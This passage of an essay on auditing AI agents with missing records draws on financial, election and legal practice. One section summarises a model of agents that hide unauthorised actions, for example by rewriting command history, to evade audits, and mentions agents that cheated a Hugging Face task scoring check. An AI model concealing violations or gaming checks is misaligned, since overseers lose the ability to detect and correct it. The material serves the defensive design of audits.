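A log that names no recipients could still support a claim that the agent stayed within its budget, because that claim doesn't depend on who was paid. A full bank statement with names would also fill the gap. Under ISA 705, the failure of one procedure doesn't limit the audit if another provides enough evidence.

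If the bank supplied no figures, the missing hour could contain a payment of any size the agent was able to make. A spending cap enforced by the bank would limit that amount even if the bank recorded nothing about the hour. With a cap of £5,000 an hour, the auditor would know that the agent couldn't have spent more than 0.25% of the month's £2 million during the gap.

### Actions that money can't measure

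This method works for payments because they add up to a total that the auditor can compare with the gap. Many of the AI agent actions that people worry about most have no such total. An agent with access to a customer database could copy all of it in the missing hour, and its good behavior in the other 743 hours of March would not reduce the harm. An auditor who judged materiality by the share of hours or actions affected would call that gap trivial.

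The auditor could instead consider what the agent's permissions allowed it to do during the gap. The configuration in State A of the email case couldn't show what the agent had sent, but it could help here if something outside the agent's control enforced it. If the agent could only read one folder and email one lawyer, it could do only limited harm in an hour without records. But if an agent has broad access, almost any gap could be pervasive, and auditors would have to disclaim so often that customers would learn little from the disclaimers.

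Financial auditing also has an incentive problem that could easily arise in audits of agents. Clients usually choose and pay their auditors, and a client would rather have a qualified opinion than a disclaimer. The auditor chooses between them by judging whether the possible effects are pervasive, and the bans on soft wording don't prevent a lenient judgment. The Pentagon has less influence over its auditor because federal law requires DoW OIG to do the audit or select an independent auditor to do it. From the 2027 financial year, DoW OIG will hire and oversee an accounting firm to do the audit.

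A company that runs agents could choose an auditor with a reputation for judging gaps immaterial. Its customers would be better protected if they or a regulator set the threshold for calling a gap pervasive before the audit begins, when nobody knows yet which records will be missing.

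## Election audits: sampling when ballots are missing

Election officials who hold risk-limiting audits already set a threshold of this kind in advance. A risk-limiting audit examines randomly chosen paper ballots to check whether the announced winner really won. Its threshold, the risk limit, is the largest chance that the audit will leave a wrong result uncorrected. Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Indian Elections*, write that legislation or regulation should ideally set the risk limit, so that auditors can't decide how hard to look at a particular contest. By 2019, seven American states and Denmark had held such audits.

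*Auditing Elections* explains that an audit with a 5 per cent risk limit has at least a 95 per cent chance of leading to a full hand count if that count would show a different winner. The chance that the announced winner actually lost is not necessarily 5 per cent, because it also depends on how often officials announce wrong results.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

1. Officials choose the risk limit.
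2. They check that the paper ballots are complete and that nobody has tampered with them.
3. They draw up a ballot manifest, which lists the containers of ballots and the number of ballots in each.
4. A random number picks one ballot from the manifest, and a person reads the vote on it.
5. The auditors update a running measure of the evidence for the announced result. If it is strong enough, they stop and the result stands. Otherwise they draw another ballot.
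6. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count all the ballots by hand, and that count replaces the announced result.

BRAVO, one of the methods that Mohanty and colleagues describe, needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose there are two candidates and the announced winner has 55 per cent of the votes. The auditors keep a running measure that starts at 1. They multiply it by 0.55/0.5 = 1.1 for each sampled ballot for the winner and by 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 for each one for the loser. With a risk limit of 5 per cent, they stop when the measure reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If the announced shares are right, this takes about 610 ballots on average, whether 20,000 people voted or 20 million.

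The number 20 is based on what happens if the announcement is wrong. If the two candidates really tied, the next ballot is as likely to multiply the measure by 1.1 as by 0.9, so on average the measure stays the same. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. If the announced winner lost, the chance is lower still.

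*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains that a risk-limiting audit can end only by stopping early or by counting every ballot, so it has no equivalent of PARTIAL. The auditors start by assuming that the announced result is wrong and keep counting until the ballots disprove that assumption.

The number of ballots an audit needs to check depends heavily on the margin, the gap between the candidates as a share of the votes. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) gives figures for the 2016 presidential election. In Alabama, where the margin was 29 points, BRAVO needed a first round of 181 ballots for a 90 per cent chance of finishing in that round. In Florida, where the margin was 1.2 points, it needed 96,608. Checking a fixed share is therefore a poor rule. India's Election Commission planned to compare paper and electronic results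 in 5 per cent of polling booths in each Assembly seat, and Mohanty and colleagues argue that this wouldn't give strong evidence that the results were right. Similarly, an auditor who promises to check 5 per cent of an agent's actions hasn't said how much assurance that will give.

Auditors need far fewer ballots if the voting machines keep a record of how they read each one. They can then run a comparison audit, in which a person checks each sampled paper ballot against the machine's record of it. The worst discrepancy is a two-vote overstatement, where the record shows a vote for the winner and the paper shows one for the loser, so correcting it cuts the winner's lead by two. For a one-point margin in Connecticut and a 5 per cent risk limit, Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, put the sample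 at about 1,200 ballots. BRAVO would need about 60,000 on average.

### Ballots that the auditors can't find

*Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) gives a rule for election audits in which a sampled ballot can't be found. For example, the manifest may list a 142nd ballot in a container that holds only 140. Or officials may know that 23,000 people voted, but the manifest lists only 22,371 ballots. The auditors then draw random numbers from 1 to 23,000. If a number leads to no ballot, called a phantom, they treat it as the ballot that would hurt the announced result most, an "evil zombie". In an audit like BRAVO, a zombie counts as a vote for the loser, or for every loser at once if there are several. In a comparison audit, it counts as a two-vote overstatement.

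This resembles the financial auditor's rule of counting a lost document as a deviation, but Bañuelos and Stark also prove that the risk limit survives. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the total of 23,000 is right, there is one phantom number for every real ballot that the manifest omits or puts in the wrong place. Imagine assigning each of those ballots to a phantom number.
2. If the auditors could find these ballots, every ballot would have the same chance of selection. The usual guarantee would hold, and a wrong result would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing.
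3. The auditors use a zombie instead, which multiplies the running measure by 0.9. The real ballot would have multiplied it by either 0.9 or 1.1, so the measure is never higher than it would have been with the real ballots.
4. A wrong result therefore can't have a better chance of reaching 20 than before.

The auditors don't need to know the exact total either. If they know only that at most 24,000 people voted, they draw numbers from 1 to 24,000. Some of the phantom numbers then correspond to no real ballot, and counting those as votes for the loser makes the audit even stricter.

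Bañuelos and Stark were surprised that auditors need to be pessimistic only about the phantoms they draw. Auditors could instead assume that all 629 missing ballots went to the loser and reduce the margin accordingly. That is also safe when the number of missing ballots is known, but it doesn't help when the total is right and some ballots are in the wrong containers.

This rule adds work only when the manifest is inaccurate, but it can then add a lot. In the BRAVO example with 629 phantoms among 23,000 numbers, the average sample rises from about 610 ballots to about 1,500 if the listed ballots split 55 to 45 as announced. If officials can say only that at most 24,000 people voted, there are 1,629 phantoms, and the audit would go to a full hand count about three times in four even though the announced winner won comfortably.

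The rule now covers physically missing ballots as well as those that the manifest lists in the wrong place. *MERGE* (2024), a design for voting at remote locations, uses it for paper ballots that are delayed or lost in the post.

### Checks before the first draw

The proof depends on facts that sampling can't establish, so officials first carry out a compliance audit. They need an upper limit on the number of ballots, and it can't come from the voting machines. The number of registered voters is a weak limit, and a count of the signatures at the polling station is a better one. Officials also need evidence that nobody lost, added, altered or swapped ballots after the vote, or that too few were affected to change the winner. Bañuelos and Stark call a risk-limiting audit "mere theater" if there isn't strong evidence that the paper is accurate.

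Some results of these checks should keep the audit from starting. If the manifest lists more ballots than there were voters, someone may have stuffed the ballot box, and Bañuelos and Stark recommend recounting the containers and looking for fraud. If enough ballots are missing to reverse the result, they recommend an investigation and a full check of the manifest. The zombie rule is meant for gaps too small to decide the election.

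Fuller and colleagues warn that errors in the manifest about as large as the margin can invalidate a conventional audit. To be safe, officials usually count the ballots in every container by hand, which Fuller and colleagues estimate takes 95 to 99 per cent of the total audit time in large states with moderate margins. They propose a faster method, in which officials weigh or measure the stacks to get a rough count that doesn't depend on the machines, and use it to test the machines' precise but untrusted count. Officials then draw containers at random, with larger ones more likely to be drawn, and count only those by hand.

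An agent's auditor could do something similar with a log that gives exact action counts and an outside service that gives only rough ones. The auditor would check that the two broadly agree for each hour, then ask the service for exact counts for a few randomly chosen hours.

Duplicate identifiers can also spoil a sample. In another method from the same paper, the auditors draw a paper ballot, read its printed identifier and look up the machine's record. If several ballots carry the same identifier, they all lead to one record, and the machine's list can then contain records that match no ballot. An attacker could use those records to change the result, and the audit would never reach them. Fuller and colleagues therefore also test the sampled ballots for repeated identifiers. An auditor of refunds should do the same with approvals, because ten refunds could all cite one genuine approval,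 and each would look fine on its own.

### Bounds on an agent's violations

The zombie rule carries over to an agent's actions. Suppose an independent list shows that the agent took N actions of the relevant kind. The auditor can check all but M of them and finds v violations. If none of the M uncheckable actions broke the rule, the violation rate is v/N. If all of them did, it is (v + M)/N. The true rate must therefore satisfy

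v/N ≤ violation rate ≤ (v + M)/N

The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds of this kind in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). The paper covers what data can show about a treatment's effect when nobody can observe how the treated people would have fared without it.

If 400 of 10,000 refunds can't be checked and there are 5 known violations, the violation rate is between 0.05 and 4.05 per cent. This range is M/N, or 4 percentage points, wide. The auditor can narrow it only with evidence about the 400, not by re-examining the other 9,600 refunds.

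Suppose managers also record their approvals in a system that the agent's team can't alter, but each approval takes an hour to look up. The auditor draws 59 of the 400 refunds at random and finds that all 59 had approval. If a share p of the 400 lacked it, the chance of drawing 59 good ones would be about (1 − p)⁵⁹. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/59) ≈ 0.0495

The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 5 per cent of the 400 refunds in the gap, or 20 refunds, broke the rule. This confidence level means that the method sets the limit too low in at most one audit in twenty. Adding the 5 known violations raises the limit to 25 refunds out of 10,000, or 0.25 per cent. The formula sets the limit slightly too high because it ignores the share of the 400 that the auditor sampled. An exact calculation gives 18 refunds instead of 20.

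Now suppose that the auditor confirms approval for 53 of the 59 and finds no trace of the other 6. Treated like zombie ballots, they count as 6 violations in 59. The limit is now the value of p at which the chance of seeing 6 or fewer violations falls to 5 per cent, which is about 19 per cent, or 76 of the 400 refunds. If the auditor had simply dropped the 6 and calculated with the 53, the limit would hardly have moved:

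| What the auditor learns about the 400 refunds | Most violations in the gap | Highest rate for all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 (certain) | 4.05% |
| 59 drawn, all approved | 20 (95% confidence) | 0.25% |
| 59 drawn, 53 approved, 6 unresolved and counted as violations | 76 (95% confidence) | 0.81% |
| The same, with the 6 dropped | 22 (no valid confidence level) | 0.27% |

The last row is misleading. The 6 refunds may have been impossible to resolve because nobody approved them, and counting them as violations guards against that possibility, as zombies do in an election audit. The 0.81 per cent figure is still only an upper limit, and each of the 6 refunds remains undecidable.

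Assuming the worst about missing records does less harm in elections, however. If zombies prevent an audit from stopping early, officials count all the ballots, and a winner who really won keeps the seat. An agent's auditor may be unable to do a full count because the missing records no longer exist. A company whose managers approved every refund in the gap could be left with a limit of 0.81 per cent and no way to lower it.

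### Who draws the sample

These limits hold only if nobody could influence which 59 refunds were sampled. A company that draws its own sample can draw several times and show the auditor the best one. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) consider a case where 10 of 1,000 records are bad and the auditor sees a tenth of them. They calculate that the chance of the auditor seeing no bad records rises from 35 per cent with one draw to 88 per cent if the company secretly draws five samples and picks the best.

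In their protocol, the company first commits to the hash of every record and registers the list of hashes with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a public source of random numbers, which neither side controls, determines the sample. The servers accept only one list under each agreed name, which prevents repeat draws as long as at least one server the auditor relies on is honest. If the company can't produce a selected record, the audit fails.

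### Extending the result to the gap

If an auditor can't look up any of the 400 refunds, the other 9,600 may be a misleading sample. Their violation rate is 5/9,600, or about 0.05 per cent. If the 400 had the same rate, they would contain 0.2 violations on average, so probably none.

As with the 10 missing entries in the 100-refund example, this is reasonable only if the gap arose by chance. If someone chose the gap to hide violations, it could contain 400 of them, and checking 96,000 more refunds outside it wouldn't change that. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which proposes a way to grade the independence of AI audits, likewise treats an incomplete record as evidence only about the part that was observed.

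The auditor can sometimes show that a gap did not arise by chance. The payment provider's list gives the amount, time and recipient of all 10,000 refunds. If the 400 are much larger than the rest, or went mostly to a few accounts, something other than chance probably produced the gap. But similar amounts and times don't prove that the gap arose by chance, because someone could have deleted the entries for unapproved refunds that were otherwise typical.

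A random draw from within the gap avoids this problem. Whatever caused the gap, the 59 refunds drawn represent all 400, so the limit of 0.25 per cent holds. But the draw requires a second record that whoever made the gap couldn't alter.

### Actions that no list contains

The limit also assumes that the agent made exactly 10,000 refunds. If it issued others through a payment service the auditor doesn't know about, the sample could not include them. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol has the same restriction. It can show that a sample was drawn fairly from the company's list, but not that the list was complete.

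Officials can limit the number of unlisted ballots because voters sign in. An agent's auditor needs some equivalent, such as a gateway that counts every payment request but doesn't record what it was for. Suppose the gateway shows that the agent can have made at most 10,200 refunds. The auditor can then add 200 phantoms to the list and count them as violations, so that the highest possible rate becomes

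(5 + 400 + 200) / 10,200 ≈ 5.9 per cent

Without such a count, the auditor can give bounds only for the listed refunds, and has to say so. Bañuelos and Stark admit their method doesn't help when there is no upper limit on the number of ballots, and they doubt any method could.

### A low rate and a single grave act

A rate of 0.25 per cent still allows for 25 violations and doesn't limit how serious they are. If exactly one of the 400 uncheckable actions was a violation, a random draw of 59 has only a 15 per cent chance of including it. The auditor would need to draw 380 to have a 95 per cent chance. Karamuk and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own protocol. When it samples 10 per cent of items, it almost always catches at least one of fifty bad items, but it misses a single bad item nine times out of ten.

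Election audits can tolerate missing a single misread ballot because they check only who won. One ballot changes the winner only if the contest is extremely close, when the audit would almost certainly end in a full hand count anyway. A rule that an agent must never send client files to the press is like an election decided by one vote, because a single violation changes the verdict. Sampling suits rules about frequent, small and similar actions, such as routine refunds. If one action could do great harm, the auditor should check every action of that kind and sample only the rest. The report must list each high-harm action that can't be checked, because a percentage would hide it.

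### Agents that respond to being audited

Unlike ballots, an agent may behave differently if it expects an audit. Gans and Holden (2026) study this in a theoretical model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it takes the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding it, for example by rewriting its command history. The provider, the company that trains and runs the agent, decides how often to audit and how heavily the agent's training objective penalises detected violations.

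In simplified form, a violation doesn't pay if

a × d × S ≥ g − c

where a is the chance of an audit, d is the chance that an audit detects the violation despite the concealment, S is the penalty, g is what the agent gains from the violation and c is what the concealment costs it. Suppose the net gain g − c is 9, d is one half and S is 100. The provider then has to audit at least 18 per cent of the time. If it raises the penalty to 1,000, 1.8 per cent is enough. Human employees can lose only so much, but a provider can set the penalty in an agent's objective as high as it likes. Rare audits can therefore be enough to deter every type of agent in the model, provided that the evidence survives concealment and the agent can't find out beforehand whether an audit is coming.

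If the agent can erase the evidence, d is zero, and so is the left side of the inequality, however large the penalty. As long as the agent loses less by erasing the evidence than it gains from the violation, no penalty or amount of auditing can deter every type. The provider then has to protect the evidence, make concealment harder or make violations less attractive, for instance by giving the agent some credit for stopping when it can't complete a task honestly.

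More auditing deters some agents, but those that still break the rules have more reason to hide it. The share of violations that audits catch can therefore fall as audits become more frequent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents commit 100 violations a month and auditors catch 50. After the provider doubles the number of audits, agents commit 40 violations, hide them better, and auditors catch 8. Violations have fallen by 60 per cent, but the number caught has fallen by 84 per cent, so judging by the number caught would overstate the improvement. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a related result in a separate model, where hidden cheating brings a larger gain than open cheating whenever the penalty it avoids is larger than the loss from hiding.

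Gans and Holden apply their model to the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tasks discussed on the message board were ones that every OpenAI model had failed to solve. The agents earned nothing by stopping, and the worst penalty they expected was disqualification, which would only lose them credit for the task. Cheating was therefore never worse for them than giving up. The scoring method was also fixed in advance, so they could benefit from learning how it worked. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' known attempts to alter it. By this account, the problems were that the penalty was too small and that the agents could study the check beforehand.

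This is a theory, and Gans and Holden caution that a penalty written into an agent's objective may not change which action the agent prefers. If agents do respond to incentives this way, how auditors treat gaps will affect how many gaps there are. An agent gains nothing by deleting the entry for an unapproved refund if the payment provider's list exposes the gap and the auditor counts it as a violation. It would do better to forge an approval, so auditors who count gaps as violations also need a record of approvals that the agent can't write to.

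## American courts: records never kept, deleted or not produced

Election officials can usually do a full hand count when some ballots are missing. A judge often has no such fallback but must still decide whether one side owes the other money. The plaintiff, who brings the case, normally has the burden of proof, so a missing record tends to help the defendant. American courts have changed that default for some kinds of missing record and kept it for others, depending largely on whether the defendant never kept the record, deleted it or failed to produce it.

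### Hours that an employer never recorded

The leading authority on records that nobody kept is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946). About 1,200 people worked at the company's plant in Michigan. In the 14 minutes before each shift, they punched a time clock, walked as far as 890 feet to their benches, put on aprons and prepared their equipment. The company paid them only from the next quarter-hour mark, so they could be clocked in for up to 56 minutes a day more than they were paid for. Seven workers and their union sued for overtime, but nobody had recorded how long the walking and preparation took.

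An appeals court dismissed the claim, partly because the workers could offer only an estimated average. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Federal law obliged employers to record hours, and the Court reasoned that dismissing such claims would "place a premium on an employer's failure to keep proper records". It set out these steps instead:

1. The worker proves that he or she did some work without proper pay.
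2. The worker offers enough evidence to show the amount "as a matter of just and reasonable inference".
3. The employer must then prove the exact amount or show that the inference is unreasonable. If it does neither, the court may award damages that are only approximate.

Under the first step, the workers still had to prove that the company owed them something, although they didn't have to prove how much because the records were missing. They lost their claim for waiting time because they hadn't shown that the company made them wait. The time clocks didn't help, because a worker at the front of the queue could punch in eight minutes before one at the back without doing any more work.

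Even an employer that believed in good faith that walking to the bench wasn't work had to pay for it on the best available estimate. Congress reversed the ruling on walking time a year later, in the Portal-to-Portal Act, but courts still apply the rule about proof.

Justice Burton dissented, joined by Justice Frankfurter. Burton thought that only five or ten minutes a day were at stake, that the workers knew better than the company how they had spent them, and that it was unfair to penalise an employer for not doing "a futile thing". He was especially concerned that recording odd minutes would be highly impractical for small businesses with fewer than 200 workers, and often fewer than 50.

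### Filling the gap with a sample

Seventy years later, in *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to a pork plant in Storm Lake, Iowa. Tyson paid its workers for time at their workstations and paid some of them for a few extra minutes to put on and take off protective gear, but it never recorded how long each person took. The case covered 3,344 workers. Tyson owed a worker overtime only if the worker's total time, including time spent on gear, came to more than 40 hours in a week.

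Kenneth Mericle, an expert in industrial relations, analysed 744 videotaped observations of people putting on and taking off gear. The averages were 21.25 minutes a day in the department where workers killed the hogs and 18 minutes in the two departments that cut and trimmed the meat. A second expert, Liesl Fox, added these averages to each worker's known hours and subtracted the extra time Tyson had already paid for. For one worker with a six-day week in the kill department, this gave

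39.125 + 2.125 − 1 = 40.25 hours

so Tyson owed a quarter of an hour of overtime. With 38 hours at the workstation instead of 39.125, the total would have been below 40 and Tyson would have owed nothing. Fox's method excluded 212 workers and put the unpaid wages of the others at about $6.7 million. The jury awarded $2.9 million.

Tyson objected that the workers wore different gear and took different amounts of time, so an average proved nothing about any one of them. The Court upheld the award six to two in March 2016 (SCOTUSblog, *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo*). It asked whether each worker could have relied on Mericle's study in a separate lawsuit. The majority thought so, because the workers did similar jobs in one plant under one pay policy, and Tyson's failure to keep records had left them no better evidence. The Court declined to approve samples in general, and a sample doesn't qualify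 if it is statistically inadequate or implausible (LexBlog, 2016).

Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Alito, argued against the result using Mericle's own data. Some workers in the cut and trim departments put on their gear at the lockers in about half a minute, while others took more than ten minutes. One employee testified to needing about two minutes for a task that took 6.4 minutes on average. If the averages were even slightly too high, another 282 workers would have had no claim. Thomas also argued that the majority had extended the 1946 rule too far. In the pottery case, a worker had to prove the violation before estimating its size, whereas Mericle's averages helped decide whether Tyson owed a worker anything.

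Chief Justice Roberts voted with the majority but had a related worry, that nobody could tell which workers the jury thought Tyson had underpaid. The jury had plainly rejected at least one of Mericle's averages, but it awarded a single sum.

These objections matter less for the total than for the individual. An average can give a fair estimate of what a company owes its whole workforce and still be wrong about most of its workers. Similarly, a sample can give a fair estimate of how many of an agent's refunds lacked approval without showing which ones.

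The courts' method is also milder than the rule for missing ballots. Election auditors count a ballot they can't find in the way that most hurts the announced result, whereas Mericle used an average that could be too high or too low. Mericle also couldn't film the hours people had already worked, so the estimate was sound only if they had taken about as long then. A customer could try something similar by sending an agent typical requests and counting how often it skips the approval step. The result would be weak evidence about March if the operator has since changed the model, or if the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test.

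### Electronic records that a party lost

An employer that never recorded hours had broken a duty to record them. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers a different failure, in which a party had an electronic record and lost it. Under the current text, which took effect in December 2015 and appears in EDRM's *Rule 37*, a federal judge asks:

1. Should the party have kept the record because a lawsuit was under way or in prospect?
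2. Did it lose the record because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it?
3. Is it impossible to restore or replace the record?
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case?
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information?

The rule provides no remedy unless the first three answers are yes. If the loss also harmed the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The severe measures, quoted in full by CloudNine, a vendor of legal evidence software, require a finding of intent. The judge may then presume that the record was unfavourable to the party that lost it, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party. An article in the legal journal Judicature points out that once the judge finds intent, the other side doesn't have to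 show that the loss harmed it.

Before 2015, whether negligence was enough for an adverse inference depended on where the case was heard. The same article lists several federal appeals courts that had accepted it as enough. The best-known decision was the Second Circuit's *Residential Funding* (2002), which the drafters set out to reject, according to the National Law Review. They wanted one national standard and were worried about cost. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2012) noted that the volume of digital information had grown enormously and that the burden of preserving it for possible lawsuits had grown too. A company that risks an adverse inference for any careless deletion has reason to keep everything.

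The committee also gave a logical reason in its note to the 2015 rule. People who destroy evidence on purpose probably expect it to hurt them, so deliberate destruction is some evidence that the records were unfavorable. Careless loss doesn't support that inference, because a careless company is about as likely to lose records that would have helped it as records that would have hurt it.

Deliberate deletion can be much stronger evidence than careless loss that a log was damaging. In an invented example, a judge starts out thinking a lost log is equally likely to have been damaging or harmless. If the company would deliberately delete 60 per cent of damaging logs but only 5 per cent of harmless ones, the deletion raises the odds that this log was damaging to 12 to 1, or a probability of 92 per cent. If a careless company loses 12 per cent of damaging logs and 10 per cent of harmless ones,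 because people take slightly less care of damaging ones, the odds rise to only 1.2 to 1, or 55 per cent.

That is a good argument against treating a careless loss as proof, but it doesn't settle who should bear the loss. The Second Circuit had reasoned that each party should bear the risk of its own negligence, and an accidental deletion can hurt the other side as badly as a deliberate one. Intent is also hard to prove, especially when the evidence of it may have disappeared with the record. According to a summary reproduced by the Drug and Device Law Blog (2016), an earlier draft of the rule partly answered this objection by making an exception where the loss had "irreparably deprived" a party of any meaningful chance to present its case. All the committee's members except the Justice Department voted to send that draft forward, but the final rule has no such exception.

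Another article in Judicature cites the committee's view that the rule prevents judges from using their inherent powers or state law to avoid the test of intent. But in 2016 the magistrate judge James Francis and the lawyer Eric Mandel argued that there are limits to how far a rule can restrict judges' inherent powers.

The new standard quickly changed outcomes. In October 2015, a court had granted an adverse inference against NuVasive, a medical device company that failed to preserve text messages from four employees. But CloudNine lists the case among several in which the inference failed under the new rule for lack of intent.

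Rule 37(e) applies only to records that once existed, so a company that never switches on detailed logging for its agents faces no penalty under the rule. Nor does the rule penalize ordinary deletion before a lawsuit is in prospect, so a company can wipe its agent's logs after 30 days if nobody has complained by then. A financial auditor would still treat that evidence as missing. An auditor who returns PARTIAL should therefore report when the records disappeared, whether another source can replace them, and when the company first knew of a dispute.

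### Crash data that Tesla said it couldn't find

Sometimes a company holds a record but doesn't produce it. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, through Key Largo, Florida. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that McGee dropped a phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

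In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs' lawyers accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. Tesla had said it couldn't find the material, but the plaintiffs' forensic expert recovered it. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the evidence was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. It called the verdict wrong and accused the plaintiffs' lawyers of inventing a story that blamed the car, although the driver had accepted responsibility from the first day.

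The jury decided in August 2025 that Tesla was 33 per cent responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks the award down into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla may owe less even if the verdict stands. According to Michigan Public (2025), the company says a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would bring the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is a multiple of all the compensation, including the driver's share, so it wouldn't reduce the award.

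In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which has filed a brief supporting Tesla, lists the case as pending. Three states have also filed in Tesla's support, asking the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

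We can't tell from the sums how much weight the jurors gave to the dispute over the data. Before the expert found the material, an outsider couldn't have known whether it had been concealed, missed in an honest search, or never recorded. Rule 37(e) wouldn't have helped much after that, because it doesn't cover records that can be restored.

In an audit of an agent, therefore, "the company found no log for that hour" and "there is no log for that hour" are different findings. The auditor can usually vouch only for the first, and should say who searched, where they looked and whether anyone outside the company could check.

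### Proposals for agent logs

Two papers from 2026 would apply ideas like these to agents. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) develops a theory of who should pay when an agent causes harm, and relies on the log to show where the agent departed from what its user authorised. In one example, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. The log should show whether anyone asked him to confirm the payment.

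If the log doesn't show this, Yao would count the gap against whoever controlled the logging. The developer or the company deploying the agent would have to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. Missing or selectively designed logs would count as evidence that the product was defective, and could justify an adverse inference or shifting the burden of proof. In the Davos case, the developer might then have to prove that the user had agreed to the sponsorship.

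The proposal supplies a duty to keep records, which the 1946 rule needs and American law mostly lacks for agents. But Yao wants courts to respond to incomplete, noisy, tampered or deliberately thin logs with the same tools, including adverse inferences. By the reasoning of Rule 37(e)'s drafters, a tampered log supports an inference about its contents, but a noisy one barely does. Rule 37(e) would also stop a federal judge from drawing that inference about a log that a company lost through carelessness. Treating poor logging as a design defect might avoid this obstacle, since the claim would then concern how the developer built the agent. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against real court decisions.

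*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) focuses more on protecting parties when somebody else has destroyed evidence. It describes a system for groups of agents, robots and people who send each other commands. The sender signs each message and cites the earlier messages that prompted it, and a recorder seals all the messages into a shared record. After an accident, the system calculates each party's degree of responsibility, from 0 to 1, and gives a range when messages are missing.

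In a simple case, agents A and B each send a command that would have been enough on its own to ship a faulty batch. Each then has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Now someone deletes B's message. If it was a harmful command, the degrees are still 1/2 each. If it wasn't, A alone caused the shipment and has a degree of 1, while B has 0. The system therefore reports

A: between 1/2 and 1

B: between 0 and 1/2

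The deletion hasn't raised the lower end of A's range, and Du and Chen prove that deletion never can for a party whose own messages all pass verification. It hasn't cleared B either. They prove that erasing evidence can lower the bottom of a culprit's range but can't push the top below the level the full record established. The report also lists each missing message and its sender. In 450 simulated deletions, the range always contained the true answer.

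They separate causing harm from being at fault. A party is culpable only if its own verified messages broke a rule that applied to it, so an agent that followed the rules can't be convicted because of a gap in the record. They also prove that wherever agents can make honest mistakes, no standard based only on the record can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch every wrong output that caused harm.

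The guarantees hold only if every command passes through the recorded channel and nobody steals a signing key. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination off the channel, the system missed some of the responsibility but still didn't assign anyone too much blame. Exact results also require components that an investigator can rerun under identical conditions, which excludes many models rented over the internet. All the evidence so far comes from simulations.

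The range shows a court how uncertain the facts are, but Du and Chen leave the court to decide who pays. A court that combined their method with Yao's burden shift should place the burden on whoever had custody of the record, because the sender of a missing message may not be the person who deleted it. If A's operator erased a message from B that would have cleared B, a rule that put the burden on the sender would punish B for the deletion.

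### Whom a burden shift would reward or punish

To compare the rules, suppose a shop hires a company to run its refund agent. The contract makes the company repay any refund that no manager approved. The company has no approval records for 1,000 refunds of £200 each, and a reliable sample suggests that 5 per cent of them lacked approval.

| Rule for the missing records | Refunds to repay | Cost to the company |
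|---|---|---|
| The shop must prove each violation | 0 | £0 |
| The court accepts a reasonable estimate | 50 | £10,000 |
| The company must prove each approval | 1,000 | £200,000 |

With complete records showing 50 violations, the company would have paid £10,000 plus the cost of keeping the records. Under the first rule, it therefore saves money by keeping none. The second rule, which resembles the 1946 rule, removes most of that advantage but gives the company little reason to start logging, because it would pay the same £10,000 with or without logs and would also have to pay for the logging. (American wage law adds a further penalty for underpayment, which the table leaves out.) Only under the third rule would good logs save this company money. It would save £190,000, although a company whose managers had approved no refunds would save nothing.

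A full burden shift thus rewards good logging most when the company has also behaved well, but it does so by making companies pay for violations that probably never happened. A company whose managers approved every refund would still owe the shop £200,000 for 1,000 proper refunds after a disk failure. Courts could reduce this injustice by starting with the reasonable estimate and reserving the full shift for companies that chose not to log or that altered their records. Rule 37(e) makes a similar distinction between curing the harm and presuming that the lost information was unfavorable.

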